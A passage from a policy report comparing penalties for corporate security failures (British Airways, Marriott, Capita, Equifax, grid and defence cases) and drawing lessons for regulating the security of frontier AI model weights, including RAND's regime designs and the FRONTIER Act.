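| A US electricity company, reportedly Duke Energy | 127 violations of grid-security rules | No known break-in | Not published | $10 million |
| University of California | A subcontractor's employee took classified material home from Los Alamos | 11 months | $3 million | $2.8 million |
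| MORSECORP | The company overstated its security to the Pentagon | No theft needed | Not published | $4.6 million |

### Three British fines

In June 2018, an intruder entered British Airways' network using the login of an employee at Swissport, a contractor. The intruder moved to systems that Swissport had no reason to use, then altered the airline's website to send card details to a lookalike address. The breach affected more than 400,000 customers, and the airline did not notice it for over two months, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO fines British Airways £20m for data breach* (2020).

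In July 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed fining British Airways £183.39 million for a security breach, according to the law firm Hunton's *ICO Fines British Airways £20 Million for Security Breach* (2020). It imposed £20 million in October 2020. The pandemic accounts for only £4 million of the difference. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), officials had calculated the first figure using a draft internal procedure based on turnover, which they dropped after the airline objected. They started again at £30 million and took off 20%, partly because the airline had responded quickly and partly because the bad publicity would itself deter it and others.

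Marriott's breach began in 2014 at Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott later bought, and went undetected until September 2018. Marriott estimated that it affected 339 million guest records. The ICO could penalise only the period after 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, which excluded most of the breach, as Wired-Gov's *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million* (2020) explains. The ICO proposed a fine of £99,200,396 but imposed one of £18.4 million, according to Hunton's *ICO Fines Marriott International £18.4 Million for Security Breach* (2020).

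ITPro's *Marriott International fined £18.4m for 2014 data breach* reports that Marriott suffered another breach in March 2020 that affected 5.2 million guests. By then, the company had known for eight months that it faced a proposed fine of nearly £100 million. The threat of that fine did not prevent this breach, though Marriott might have suffered more breaches without it.

Capita, an outsourcing company that runs pension schemes, took about 58 hours to isolate an infected laptop after its systems raised an alert in March 2023. The attacker gained control of a powerful administrator account and stole data about 6,656,037 people. Capita had missed its own response targets since at least September 2022 and knew that its security team was too small to meet them.

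The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) sets out how the ICO arrived at a modest fine when the legal maximum was high. The ICO fined two companies in the group and calculated each fine separately.

| Stage of the calculation | Capita plc | Pensions subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | £96.9 million | £48.4 million |
| Starting point, based on seriousness | £38.7 million | £31.5 million |
| After aggravating and mitigating factors | £32.9 million | £25.2 million |
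| After a 65% cut to keep the fines proportionate | £11.5 million | £8.8 million |
| After settlement | £8 million | £6 million |

The ICO made the largest cut at the fourth stage, reasoning that both fines would fall on the same group, that Capita had low profit margins and had admitted liability, and that regulators have a duty to consider economic growth. Capita also argued that it didn't need to be deterred because it had already fixed the problems. The ICO rejected this argument because fines are also meant to deter other companies. Capita agreed not to appeal in return for the final discount, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

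British Airways paid about 4% of the maximum legal fine. Capita's combined fine was about 14% of the maximum for the group. If the European Commission were equally lenient with the hypothetical AI developer in the previous section, whose maximum fine is $900 million, the developer would pay about $37 million to $130 million. Calculations that assume the maximum fine therefore probably overstate how much a fine deters.

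European authorities have sometimes been stricter. In September 2024, Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords in readable form on internal systems, although the regulator had no evidence that anyone had misused them. The case shows that a regulator can impose a substantial fine for poor security without waiting for a known theft, though this fine came more than five years after Meta itself reported the problem.

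An ICO penalty notice requires a company to pay a fine, which goes to the Treasury. The ICO can order repairs through a separate notice, but the three companies had already made changes themselves. Marriott, for example, added real-time monitoring and better tools to detect intruders. It is hard to say how far fear of the fine prompted these changes, because a company that has just lost millions of records has many other reasons to improve its monitoring.

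### Equifax and the use of consent orders

In March 2017, Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, received a warning about a critical flaw in software it used. Its security team ordered staff to install the fix within 48 hours but did not check that they had. Hackers used the flaw to enter its network, where they found administrators' passwords stored in plain text. They stole data about roughly 147 million people before the company noticed suspicious traffic in July.

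Two years later, the FTC (2019) announced that Equifax had agreed to pay at least $575 million. Of this, $300 million went to a consumer fund, which could grow by another $125 million. American states and territories received $175 million, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices financial companies, received a $100 million civil penalty. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc* confirms the penalty and the possible total of $700 million.

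Equifax's minimum payment was about 17% of its 2018 revenue of $3.4 billion. The EU's AI Act would cap a fine on a company of that size at roughly $100 million. Equifax had to pay more because several authorities acted together under different laws, and because compensation counted towards the total. In a related settlement with consumers, the company also had to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years, more than three times what it paid to the states and the CFPB combined.

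The FTC's part of the settlement was a consent order, an agreement that a court or agency can enforce. It requires Equifax to run a detailed security programme and have its board certify every year that the company complies. An outside assessor approved by the FTC examines the programme every two years and must take samples, interview staff and name the evidence behind each conclusion.

In addition to a fine, a consent order requires the company to show for years that it has fixed the problem. It also makes a second failure easier to punish, because the FTC no longer has to argue about what the law requires. In 2010, LifeLock, which sells protection against identity theft, accepted an FTC order that required a proper security programme. It paid $12 million in that case. In 2015, it agreed to pay $100 million after the FTC accused it of breaking the order.

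Assessments can also be wrongly reassuring. Facebook had been under an FTC privacy order since 2012, and its outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period that ended in early 2017. A year later, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The stricter rules for Equifax's assessor address part of this problem, but Equifax still pays for the assessments.

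FTC security orders commonly last 20 years and require an assessment every two years. Two years is a long gap for a frontier developer, which may replace its flagship model and rebuild its clusters several times between assessments. An order for such a company would need to require more frequent assessments, or a new one whenever the company moves its model weights to a new system.

Consent orders also usually start long after the breach. The FTC and Marriott agreed on one in October 2024, ten years after the intrusion at Starwood. Marriott paid US states $52 million at the same time but paid the FTC no fine. The order may well prevent a future breach, but the assessments it requires would have helped Marriott's customers much more in 2014.

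### The power grid

In January 2019, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that sets and enforces security rules for the grid, proposed fining a utility $10 million for 127 violations of those rules. The company had reported most of the violations itself, and it was unclear whether hackers had ever got in, according to CIO Dive. NERC withheld the company's name for security reasons, but E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* cited sources who identified it as Duke Energy.

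Managers at a utility fined over its cybersecurity had "passively accepted" earlier violations and let systemic problems continue for more than five years, according to NERC's notice, quoted in Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*. GlobalSpec's *Utility hit with record fine for cybersecurity violations* reports that the company agreed to set up a central department to oversee compliance, buy tools to track its equipment and settings, and train staff at several levels.

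If the company was Duke, the record fine equalled less than four hours of its revenue. The new department and tools probably mattered more than the money. The case still supports penalties triggered by inspections, because NERC obtained those changes without waiting for a blackout. Later fines in 2019 came from audits led by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC. They would bring the year's total to $12.4 million, nearly three times the 2018 total, according to E&E News' *Twin $1M fines add to record year for grid enforcement*.

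The total is small partly because NERC deals with many violations without large fines. Secrecy also limits what other companies can learn from a penalty. In 2020, the federal commission and NERC stopped publishing notices about violations of the grid's cybersecurity rules because they feared the notices would help attackers. A regulator of AI developers would also have to decide whether to publish violations, though it could name the developer and the fine without describing the weakness.

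### Secrets taken from Los Alamos

The closest of these cases to a theft of model weights occurred at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In October 2006, local police found classified material from the laboratory at the home of a 22-year-old archivist who worked for a subcontractor. She had taken 1,219 pages and a dozen data devices, many of them classified as secret, according to Diverse, a magazine about higher education. According to the notice of violation, the University of California, which had run the laboratory until that year, had failed to correct a known vulnerability.

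The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, sent the University of California a preliminary notice in July 2007 and imposed a $3 million penalty in September, according to its *Final Notice of Violation Issued to the University of California* (2007). The NNSA (2007) announced that it accepted $2.8 million in December, and that the university took responsibility and gave up its right to go to court.

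By then the university no longer ran the laboratory alone, so a new operator, Los Alamos National Security, had to make the main repairs. The government proposed fining the company only $300,000, but it also issued a compliance order with specific security measures and a timetable. Each violation of the order could cost the company up to $100,000 a day, Government Technology reported. A three-day delay on one measure could therefore cost as much as the proposed fine.

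That compliance order is a good template for orders to secure model weights. It specified the repairs, set deadlines and made delay expensive. The Energy Department could impose it fairly easily because it owned the laboratory, employed the operator as a contractor and had its own security specialists. No regulator has a similar relationship with a private AI developer.

### Settlements with defence contractors

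Since 2021, the Justice Department has run a campaign under the False Claims Act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. Anyone who knows about such a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and normally receives 15% to 30% of any money recovered.

In January 2021, MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, told the Pentagon that its security score was 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the score was −142. The company corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and a whistleblower received $851,000.

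Other settlements have been similar in size. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024, and Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million in May 2025. These sums are tiny for the largest contractors, but the government only needed evidence that the supplier had knowingly provided less security than it promised, not proof that anyone had stolen information.

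The settlements mainly require payment. They leave security fixes to the Pentagon's contract rules, under which a supplier with poor security can lose future work. For a contractor that depends on defence work, that loss could easily exceed the settlement. Losing defence work would be less of a threat to an AI developer with millions of private customers.

### Why penalties fail in court

LabMD was a small American company that tested samples for cancer. An employee installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In June 2018, a federal appeals court cancelled the order because it did not require the company to stop any specific practice and gave judges no clear way to decide whether the company had obeyed it.

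The LabMD ruling did not remove the FTC's power to act against careless security, because the court assumed for the sake of argument that such carelessness could be an unfair business practice. The FTC responded with more specific orders, and the Equifax order a year later named measures such as software updates and intrusion detection. The EU's courts don't have to follow American rulings, but they could also reject an order that told an AI developer only to make its security "adequate". An order requiring two approvals for every transfer of weights would be much easier to defend.

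Specific rules can fail too if officials draft them badly. The American health department fined the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center $4.3 million after a laptop was stolen and two USB drives were lost, all unencrypted. An appeals court cancelled the fine in January 2021. The rule required hospitals to have "a mechanism" for encryption, and the hospital had one, even though staff had not used it on those devices. The court also held that losing data to a thief was not a "disclosure", because the word suggests a deliberate act. A rule for AI developers should therefore require them to encrypt every copy of the weights, not just to have an encryption policy.

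The FTC also cannot fine most first offenders, which is why the $100 million penalty against Equifax went to the CFPB. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not obtain refunds for consumers through its main power to seek court injunctions. A first FTC case over stolen model weights would therefore probably cost the developer little money unless another authority joined it.

The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, tried to use investor-protection laws to punish poor security. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claim that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls. The SEC dropped the rest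 in November 2025, almost five years after the attack became public.

The judge had allowed one part of the case to continue, over specific security claims on SolarWinds' website. In October 2024, four SolarWinds customers settled with the SEC for between $990,000 and $4 million each, over misleading descriptions of how the attack had affected them. False statements are thus a firmer basis for a penalty than weak security, which gives AI developers another reason to keep their published promises vague.

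### Does security improve afterwards?

Researchers can rarely see how secure a company is, so they measure something related to it. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) examined harm to consumers. These laws require companies to tell people about stolen data. American states adopted them at different times, so the paper could compare identity theft reported to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without them. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

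Companies might have improved their security to avoid sending embarrassing notices, but consumers might also have cancelled their cards after receiving one. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and the second would not help with model weights, because nobody can cancel a copied model.

Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked more directly at security in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* He tracked the age of the software on American companies' web servers, since old versions often contain known flaws. Disclosure laws led companies to use newer software, but only by a few per cent. Software age is better evidence about precautions than a count of breaches, though web server software is cheap to update and is only one part of a company's defences.

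Counts of reported breaches are harder to interpret. A disclosure law can increase reports even as security improves, because companies reveal incidents they would once have kept quiet. Greenwood and Vaaler's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no convincing evidence that these laws reduced breaches, though better reporting could have hidden a small improvement.

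Heavy penalties could reduce the number of breaches reported. British Airways argued that large fines would discourage companies from reporting. The ICO answered that concealment leads to a higher fine and that the airline had received credit for its prompt report. This is a reasonable incentive to report, but some managers risk concealment anyway. In 2016, while the FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, the company paid hackers $100,000 to keep quiet about the theft of data on 57 million people. The theft became public a year later. Uber paid American states $148 million, and a jury convicted its former head of security of obstructing the FTC.

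*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) used a statistical model of how long American health-care organisations went without a security failure. Organisations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures afterwards than those that invested in response to one, and they got more protection for their money. The benefit of investing early was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment.

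The study supports acting before an incident, but its support for mandates is weaker than it first appears. Well-run organisations may both invest early and suffer fewer breaches for other reasons, so the study doesn't prove that early spending caused the difference. It also doesn't show that compulsory spending is useless. A rule may still be worth having if it gets half the benefit from a company that would otherwise have done nothing.

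In a later study, Kwon and Johnson (2018) examined a government programme that paid hospitals to meet standards for electronic records, including some on security. Hospitals that declared they met the standards had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but did not keep improving the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Certifying once evidently doesn't keep an organisation improving, which is a reason to repeat assessments, as consent orders do.

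### Fined companies and their competitors

A fine could matter much more to a company's competitors than to the company itself, which has usually begun fixing its security by the time it pays. But most evidence on GDPR fines concerns the fined company, and much of it comes from financial markets. *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2023) compared share prices after a fine with the prices predicted from market movements. Companies lost about 1% of their value on average within three days, and in most cases the loss was far larger than the fine.

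A fall in share price shows that investors noticed the fine, but it doesn't show that the company became more secure. Many of the fines in such studies also punish improper use of data, which has little to do with intruders. But the result is evidence against the argument that fines are too small to matter. A 1% fall for the hypothetical AI developer worth $600 billion would be $6 billion, almost seven times the maximum EU fine. That is still less than a third of the extra $20 billion loss that would make the expensive security package worthwhile in the earlier example.

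There is less evidence about how competitors respond. *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) found signs that companies strengthened their internal controls after data breaches at others in their industry. The breaches alone may have prompted this, so the finding does not show that fines would have any further effect.

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and found that an additional fine reduced violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from the regulator's tougher reputation. Sanctions milder than a fine had no measurable effect.

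The pollution result is the strongest evidence in favour of fines. However, regulators had regular measurements of what the mills discharged, so managers had good reason to expect that violations would be detected. The owners of a badly protected cluster might see a rival pay a large fine and conclude only that the rival was unlucky to get caught. Regulators would need similar regular measurements for fines to work as well on AI developers.

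The GDPR also led companies to store less data, which leaves them with less to lose in a breach. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) found that companies in the EU stored 26% less data than comparable American companies after the law took effect. An AI developer can't discard its best model, but it can keep fewer copies of the weights and delete the versions it no longer needs.

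### Which results apply to model weights?

The cases of plain neglect apply best to AI developers. An unpatched flaw, an unanswered alert or a contractor's login with too much access could expose model weights as easily as card numbers. These failures are also cheap enough to fix that even a modest penalty might change a company's behaviour. The case of the Los Alamos archivist closely resembles that of a researcher who keeps weights on a laptop.

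In 2020, the US Justice Department charged four members of China's military with the Equifax theft. The attackers had used a flaw with a published fix, so basic security can matter even against a state. But none of these cases tested whether a fine would persuade a company to build an isolated network that could resist a state's best efforts, and regulators have almost no experience with that.

Regulators enforcing personal data laws also learn of breaches in ways that would often be unavailable after a theft of model weights. Banks notice fraud on stolen cards, customers complain, and companies have to notify the people affected. A spy who runs a copied model in private produces none of these signs. Even if the theft is discovered, a penalty two years later would concern a model the developer has probably replaced and systems it may no longer use.

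Fines could be more effective against frontier AI developers than in these other industries because there are so few developers. All of them would hear about the first large penalty, and their lawyers would study it closely. But researchers would find it hard to estimate the effect with perhaps a dozen companies and very few penalties to compare. A regulator would have to decide how much to rely on fines long before anyone could measure whether they work.

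Rewards for whistleblowers may need to be larger. MORSECORP's whistleblower received $851,000, which is a lot for most employees but less than some AI engineers earn in a year. A share of a fine of several hundred million dollars would be a stronger incentive, but the False Claims Act offers whistleblowers a share only when the government has lost money. A law on model weights could pay a similar share for evidence of a false security claim, even if the government was not a customer.

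## What would enforcement before an incident look like, and what would it cost?

To enforce security before anything goes wrong, a regulator has to decide which attackers a developer must withstand, approve the developer's plan, test it, and stop the work if the developer won't fix what the tests reveal. The United States already does this at nuclear power plants. Researchers at RAND have drawn up a similar system for AI, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 contains parts of such a system. The checking would probably cost a large developer less than 0.1% of its revenue, but the security measures and the delays they cause would cost much more.

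### How it works at nuclear power plants

Running a nuclear reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator must be able to defeat attackers that the NRC defines in advance. The public definition describes well-trained people who are willing to kill and die, and who may have help from an employee, use vehicle bombs or attack the plant's computers. The NRC keeps the attackers' number and weapons secret.

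A nuclear plant's operator writes a security plan and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it. The plan then becomes part of the licence, so leaving a guard post empty breaches the licence even if nobody attacks. NRC inspectors work full-time at each plant, and security specialists also visit. At least once every three years, mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core. If they succeed, the plant has to put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave.

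In the 1990s, under an earlier version of this programme, mock attacks exposed significant weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants, although the operators' plans had been approved and they knew the date months ahead. Failures have since become much rarer, and the NRC now rates nearly all its security findings as having very low significance. Plants have probably improved, because they added guards and barriers after the attacks of September 2001. But operators still know when a mock attack is coming, so the results show how well a plant can defend itself when it is ready.

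The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has twice acted against the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because staff were sleeping on duty, though there had been no accident in either case. In 1987, it ordered the plant to shut down because control-room staff were sleeping, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. In March 2007, a former security manager warned the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the complaint to the operator, which found nothing. The NRC sent its own inspectors only in September, after a television station obtained a guard's video of his colleagues asleep. It later fined the operator $65,000, and the guards' employer lost its contract.

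Mitch and colleagues note that the NRC can also change or revoke a licence, and that it estimates the costs and benefits of new rules before imposing them. In recent years the NRC has charged each reactor roughly $5 million a year, plus about $300 for each hour its staff spend on that plant's inspections and applications. These fees cover safety oversight as well as security. Some people think the rules are too strict, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise them, including those on security, to remove unnecessary burdens.

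A regulator of AI developers could copy the order of these steps more easily than their timing, because AI systems change too fast to wait three years between tests. A developer can also train its next model in another country, whereas a nuclear operator can't move its reactor. The NRC's approach of approving a security plan and then testing it with mock attacks would still work well, because the 1990s tests found weaknesses that the approved plans had not prevented.

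### RAND's three designs

Mitch and colleagues drew on the American regulatory regime for nuclear power and six others to design three regimes for AI. Under government-enforced standards, Congress would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power over all developers of large models. Under authorisation for federal use, government agencies would buy only from developers that had passed a security assessment. Under industry certification, developers would set up a consortium to write standards and certify the developers that met them.

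| Design | Who it covers | Security RAND expects | Burden on industry | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers, with duties that grow with the computing power used in training | High | High | Suspension of training or release |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Loss of federal customers |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low to moderate | Loss of the certificate, with publicity |

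These ratings are judgements, because Mitch and colleagues had too little data on older regimes to rank them by results. They interviewed 17 people in early 2025, few of them current employees of AI companies. The ratings depend mostly on who is covered. A voluntary scheme has to demand less, because it will lose members if it demands too much. That reasoning is sound, but the "high" rating for government-enforced standards assumes that Congress would fund the regulator and that the standards would be good.

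Authorisation for federal use would be quicker to set up, because the White House could start it through purchasing rules without a new law. It would mainly aim to prevent tampering with models that agencies rely on. When RAND's study appeared in 2025, agencies could already use several leading models through approved cloud services, but that approval did not apply the full set of controls to the systems where developers had built the models. The new scheme would close this gap. Developers would need roughly SL1 to SL3 for models that handle personnel data, SL4 for law enforcement data and SL5 for secret intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, so the government might have to waive its own rule or do without the best models for secret work.

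An advantage of industry certification is that developers know their own systems and might take the rules more seriously if they wrote them. The consortium would accredit auditors, settle disputes and keep a public register of certified models. But a developer could avoid the rules by not joining, and the electricity industry's experience with voluntary standards before 2005 suggests that some members would ignore them.

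### What the strictest design would require

Government-enforced standards would sort models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them:

- **More than 10^26 operations.** The developer must plan to withstand attacks by states. It faces regular audits, continuous reporting and penetration tests by government teams.
- **Between 10^23 and 10^26.** The developer must write a plan that meets a set of baseline measures and undergo an audit every year.
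- **Fewer than 10^23.** The developer must register its models, meet the baseline and certify this itself.

The baseline would be roughly SL3, and the goals for the largest models would fall between SL3 and SL4. So even RAND's strictest design would not require a developer to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The thresholds are only examples, and the middle group is very wide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which would put it in the same group as models trained on a hundredth of that. Regulators use computing power because they can measure it before training, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) suggests letting officials decide case by case for models between 10^24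 and 10^26 operations, much as American bank regulators choose which medium-sized banks need extra supervision. This would catch a small but dangerous model, but it would make it harder for developers to know in advance which rules applied to them.

All developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. They would also send the regulator scans of their networks and a quarterly summary of lesser incidents, including how quickly they detected and responded to them. These reports would give the regulator a regular measurement, which regulators had when they imposed fines for pollution but mostly lacked when they imposed fines for data breaches.

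### One deficient developer

The invented developer from earlier sections, with revenue of $30 billion a year, shows how these powers would work together. It has registered its newest model, and the regulator has approved its security plan. In March, a National Security Agency team attacks its network with permission. The team gets in through an account that a contractor uses to maintain the cooling system, and from there reaches storage holding partly trained versions of the next model. Nobody at the developer notices the intrusion for nine days.

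The regulator writes a corrective action plan. It gives the developer 30 days to fix the critical failure, by separating the cooling network from the storage, and 90 days to fix the moderate one, by improving its monitoring. Each month, the developer reports its progress to an official by video call. While working on the logs, its engineers discover that someone else used the contractor's account in January. They report this within 72 hours and start checking whether any weights were copied out of its systems.

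The developer finishes the monitoring early but puts off separating the networks because that would interrupt a training run for a week. After 30 days, the regulator can start fining it. RAND's example penalties run from $100,000 for gaps in paperwork to $10 million for repeated failure to put core measures in place. The regulator chooses $5 million, or about an hour and a half of the developer's revenue, and the developer pays and continues training.

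The regulator now treats the delay as wilful negligence, for which the penalty starts at $10 million and can grow by $5 million a day. RAND suggests capping total fines at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2%, which is $600 million for this developer. The fine would reach that cap in a little under four months. If finishing the run early were worth more than $600 million, the developer could pay the fine and continue.

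As a last step, the regulator orders the developer to stop training until the networks are separate. The developer had put off the work to avoid a week's interruption. Suspension succeeds where the fines failed because the developer now loses a day of training for every day it delays, so it does the work at once. But stopping training doesn't protect weights already in storage, so the order should also require the developer to disconnect that storage in the meantime.

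For any developer with revenue below $500 million, the cap of 2% of revenue is less than the $10 million minimum penalty for critical violations. The regulator would have to rely on suspension even sooner for these developers.

### From persuasion to loss of licence

RAND's design starts gently and becomes harsher only if the developer doesn't cooperate. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the reasoning for this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases end. The levels above it are, in ascending order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and permanent loss of the licence.

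Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion because it is cheap and because many companies want to comply. These companies may hide problems and contest every demand if officials treat them as criminals. But persuasion works on reluctant companies only if they know that harsher measures will follow if they refuse. A regulator also needs several sanctions between a warning and closure. If closure is its only serious sanction, companies will guess, often correctly, that the regulator won't dare to use it.

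The pyramid assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other many times and that the company's early failures can be corrected, but a theft of model weights can't be undone. If testers find an open route to the weights, the regulator should order the developer to close it that day and leave persuasion for problems such as incomplete records. The study of American pulp and paper mills also provides some evidence against relying on the lower steps, since fines reduced violations but milder sanctions had no measurable effect. The milder sanctions may have failed because the mills didn't expect anything worse to follow.

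Fines after incidents belong in the middle of the pyramid, and the earlier steps make them easier to impose fairly. Suppose thieves use the cooling-system account to copy the weights. If nobody had tested the developer's security, officials would have to argue about whether it had been "adequate". If the developer had already missed a 30-day deadline to close that route, officials could prove the failure from their own files and set the fine near the maximum. A developer that had passed its tests and made every repair on time might pay nothing.

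The European Commission can withdraw a model and fine its provider, which are the top and middle of this pyramid. Its power to order a particular repair, the step between them, is weaker.

### The FRONTIER Act and a rival bill

On 23 July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill covers one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the pair had released earlier (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will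 have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These frameworks must cover how a developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. California's SB 53 has no such minimum requirements. The Under Secretary might be able to use this power to demand a particular level of security, but a developer could argue that the requirements only govern what its framework has to describe.

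The bill's duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. One with revenue above $5 billion that has spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. Unlike the yearly audit, the verifier would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough.

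A verifier would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time as the developer. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended repairs, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on that answer. These duties would cover models that the developer uses only internally, so a developer could not escape them by arguing, as OpenAI and Anthropic could in Europe, that it had not yet released the model.

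The bill is clearer about reporting security problems than about fixing them. It would penalise a developer for refusing a verifier access or failing to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but a developer that responds by saying it will do nothing doesn't clearly violate the bill. The Under Secretary would decide by regulation when corrective action becomes compulsory. If those regulations were weak, the verifier in the example could report the open route through the cooling system twice a year without anyone having to close it.

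Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also have to report a loss of control over a model. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, but Goyal and colleagues point out that it did not trigger the reporting duty in California's law.

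The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, about 1.2% of the hypothetical developer's revenue. The US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who chose to take part could also ask a court to order compliance.

Developers in the two larger groups would have to register and pay a fee before developing or running a frontier model. Registration is much weaker than a nuclear licence, because the developer would only have to disclose its owners, addresses and contacts, and nobody would have to approve its security first. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

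The bill does give the Secretary of Commerce one power like the NRC's. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It could also be limited to the period when certain security measures were missing, which would suit badly protected weights. The Secretary would have to show only that a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe existed or soon would, not that a catastrophe was about to happen. But a developer could argue that an open route to the weights doesn't create such a risk without signs that someone dangerous could use it. RAND's regulator could suspend training on the basis of severe or repeated violations alone.

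Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter approach in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department could ask for the model's code and weights, which would allow deeper tests but give it more copies to protect. It runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with secrets of this value, though Los Alamos shows that such experience doesn't guarantee security. The bill is mainly about what models can do, so a developer could take part in every test and still store its weights carelessly.

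### Approval before training

Belfield proposes that regulators act earlier still, before a large training run begins. Developers would first have to notify the government of such runs. Later, they might have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do before they build a plant. The safety case would cover the model's expected abilities and the developer's information security and testing plans. Eventually, developers might need a regulator's approval for each run, as some regulators already require for rocket launches and dangerous biological experiments.

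This timing suits security because valuable weights exist long before a model goes on sale, and a developer can fix its networks more cheaply before a training run than during one. A safety case is also easier to write about security than about a model's abilities, because the data centre already exists and testers can attack it, while nobody can be sure before training what the model will be able to do.

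The main drawback is delay. If approval took three months, thousands of expensive chips might sit idle, or developers might split a run into pieces to stay below the threshold. A regulator could avoid much of this by approving the data centre and the company's procedures once, then requiring only a brief notification for each run unless something important had changed.

Belfield would enforce these rules partly by letting governments stop a developer from buying large numbers of advanced chips until it complied. Auditors could check for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a late response may mean that a chip is running unreported work. Denying chips is a strong threat because a developer can't pay its way out of it. But it affects only future purchases, so a developer that already had enough chips for its next model could ignore it for a while.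 Belfield acknowledges that the threat would also weaken if better methods let developers train leading models with far fewer chips.

### Compulsory insurance

Nuclear operators must also carry insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site has $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, all US operators contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. This makes roughly $16 billion available in total. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether its competitors are careful.

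Cristian Trout proposed something similar for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers would be liable, up to a limit, for catastrophes their models caused, even if they had not been careless, and would have to insure against that liability. Insurers would then inspect developers and charge the careless ones more.

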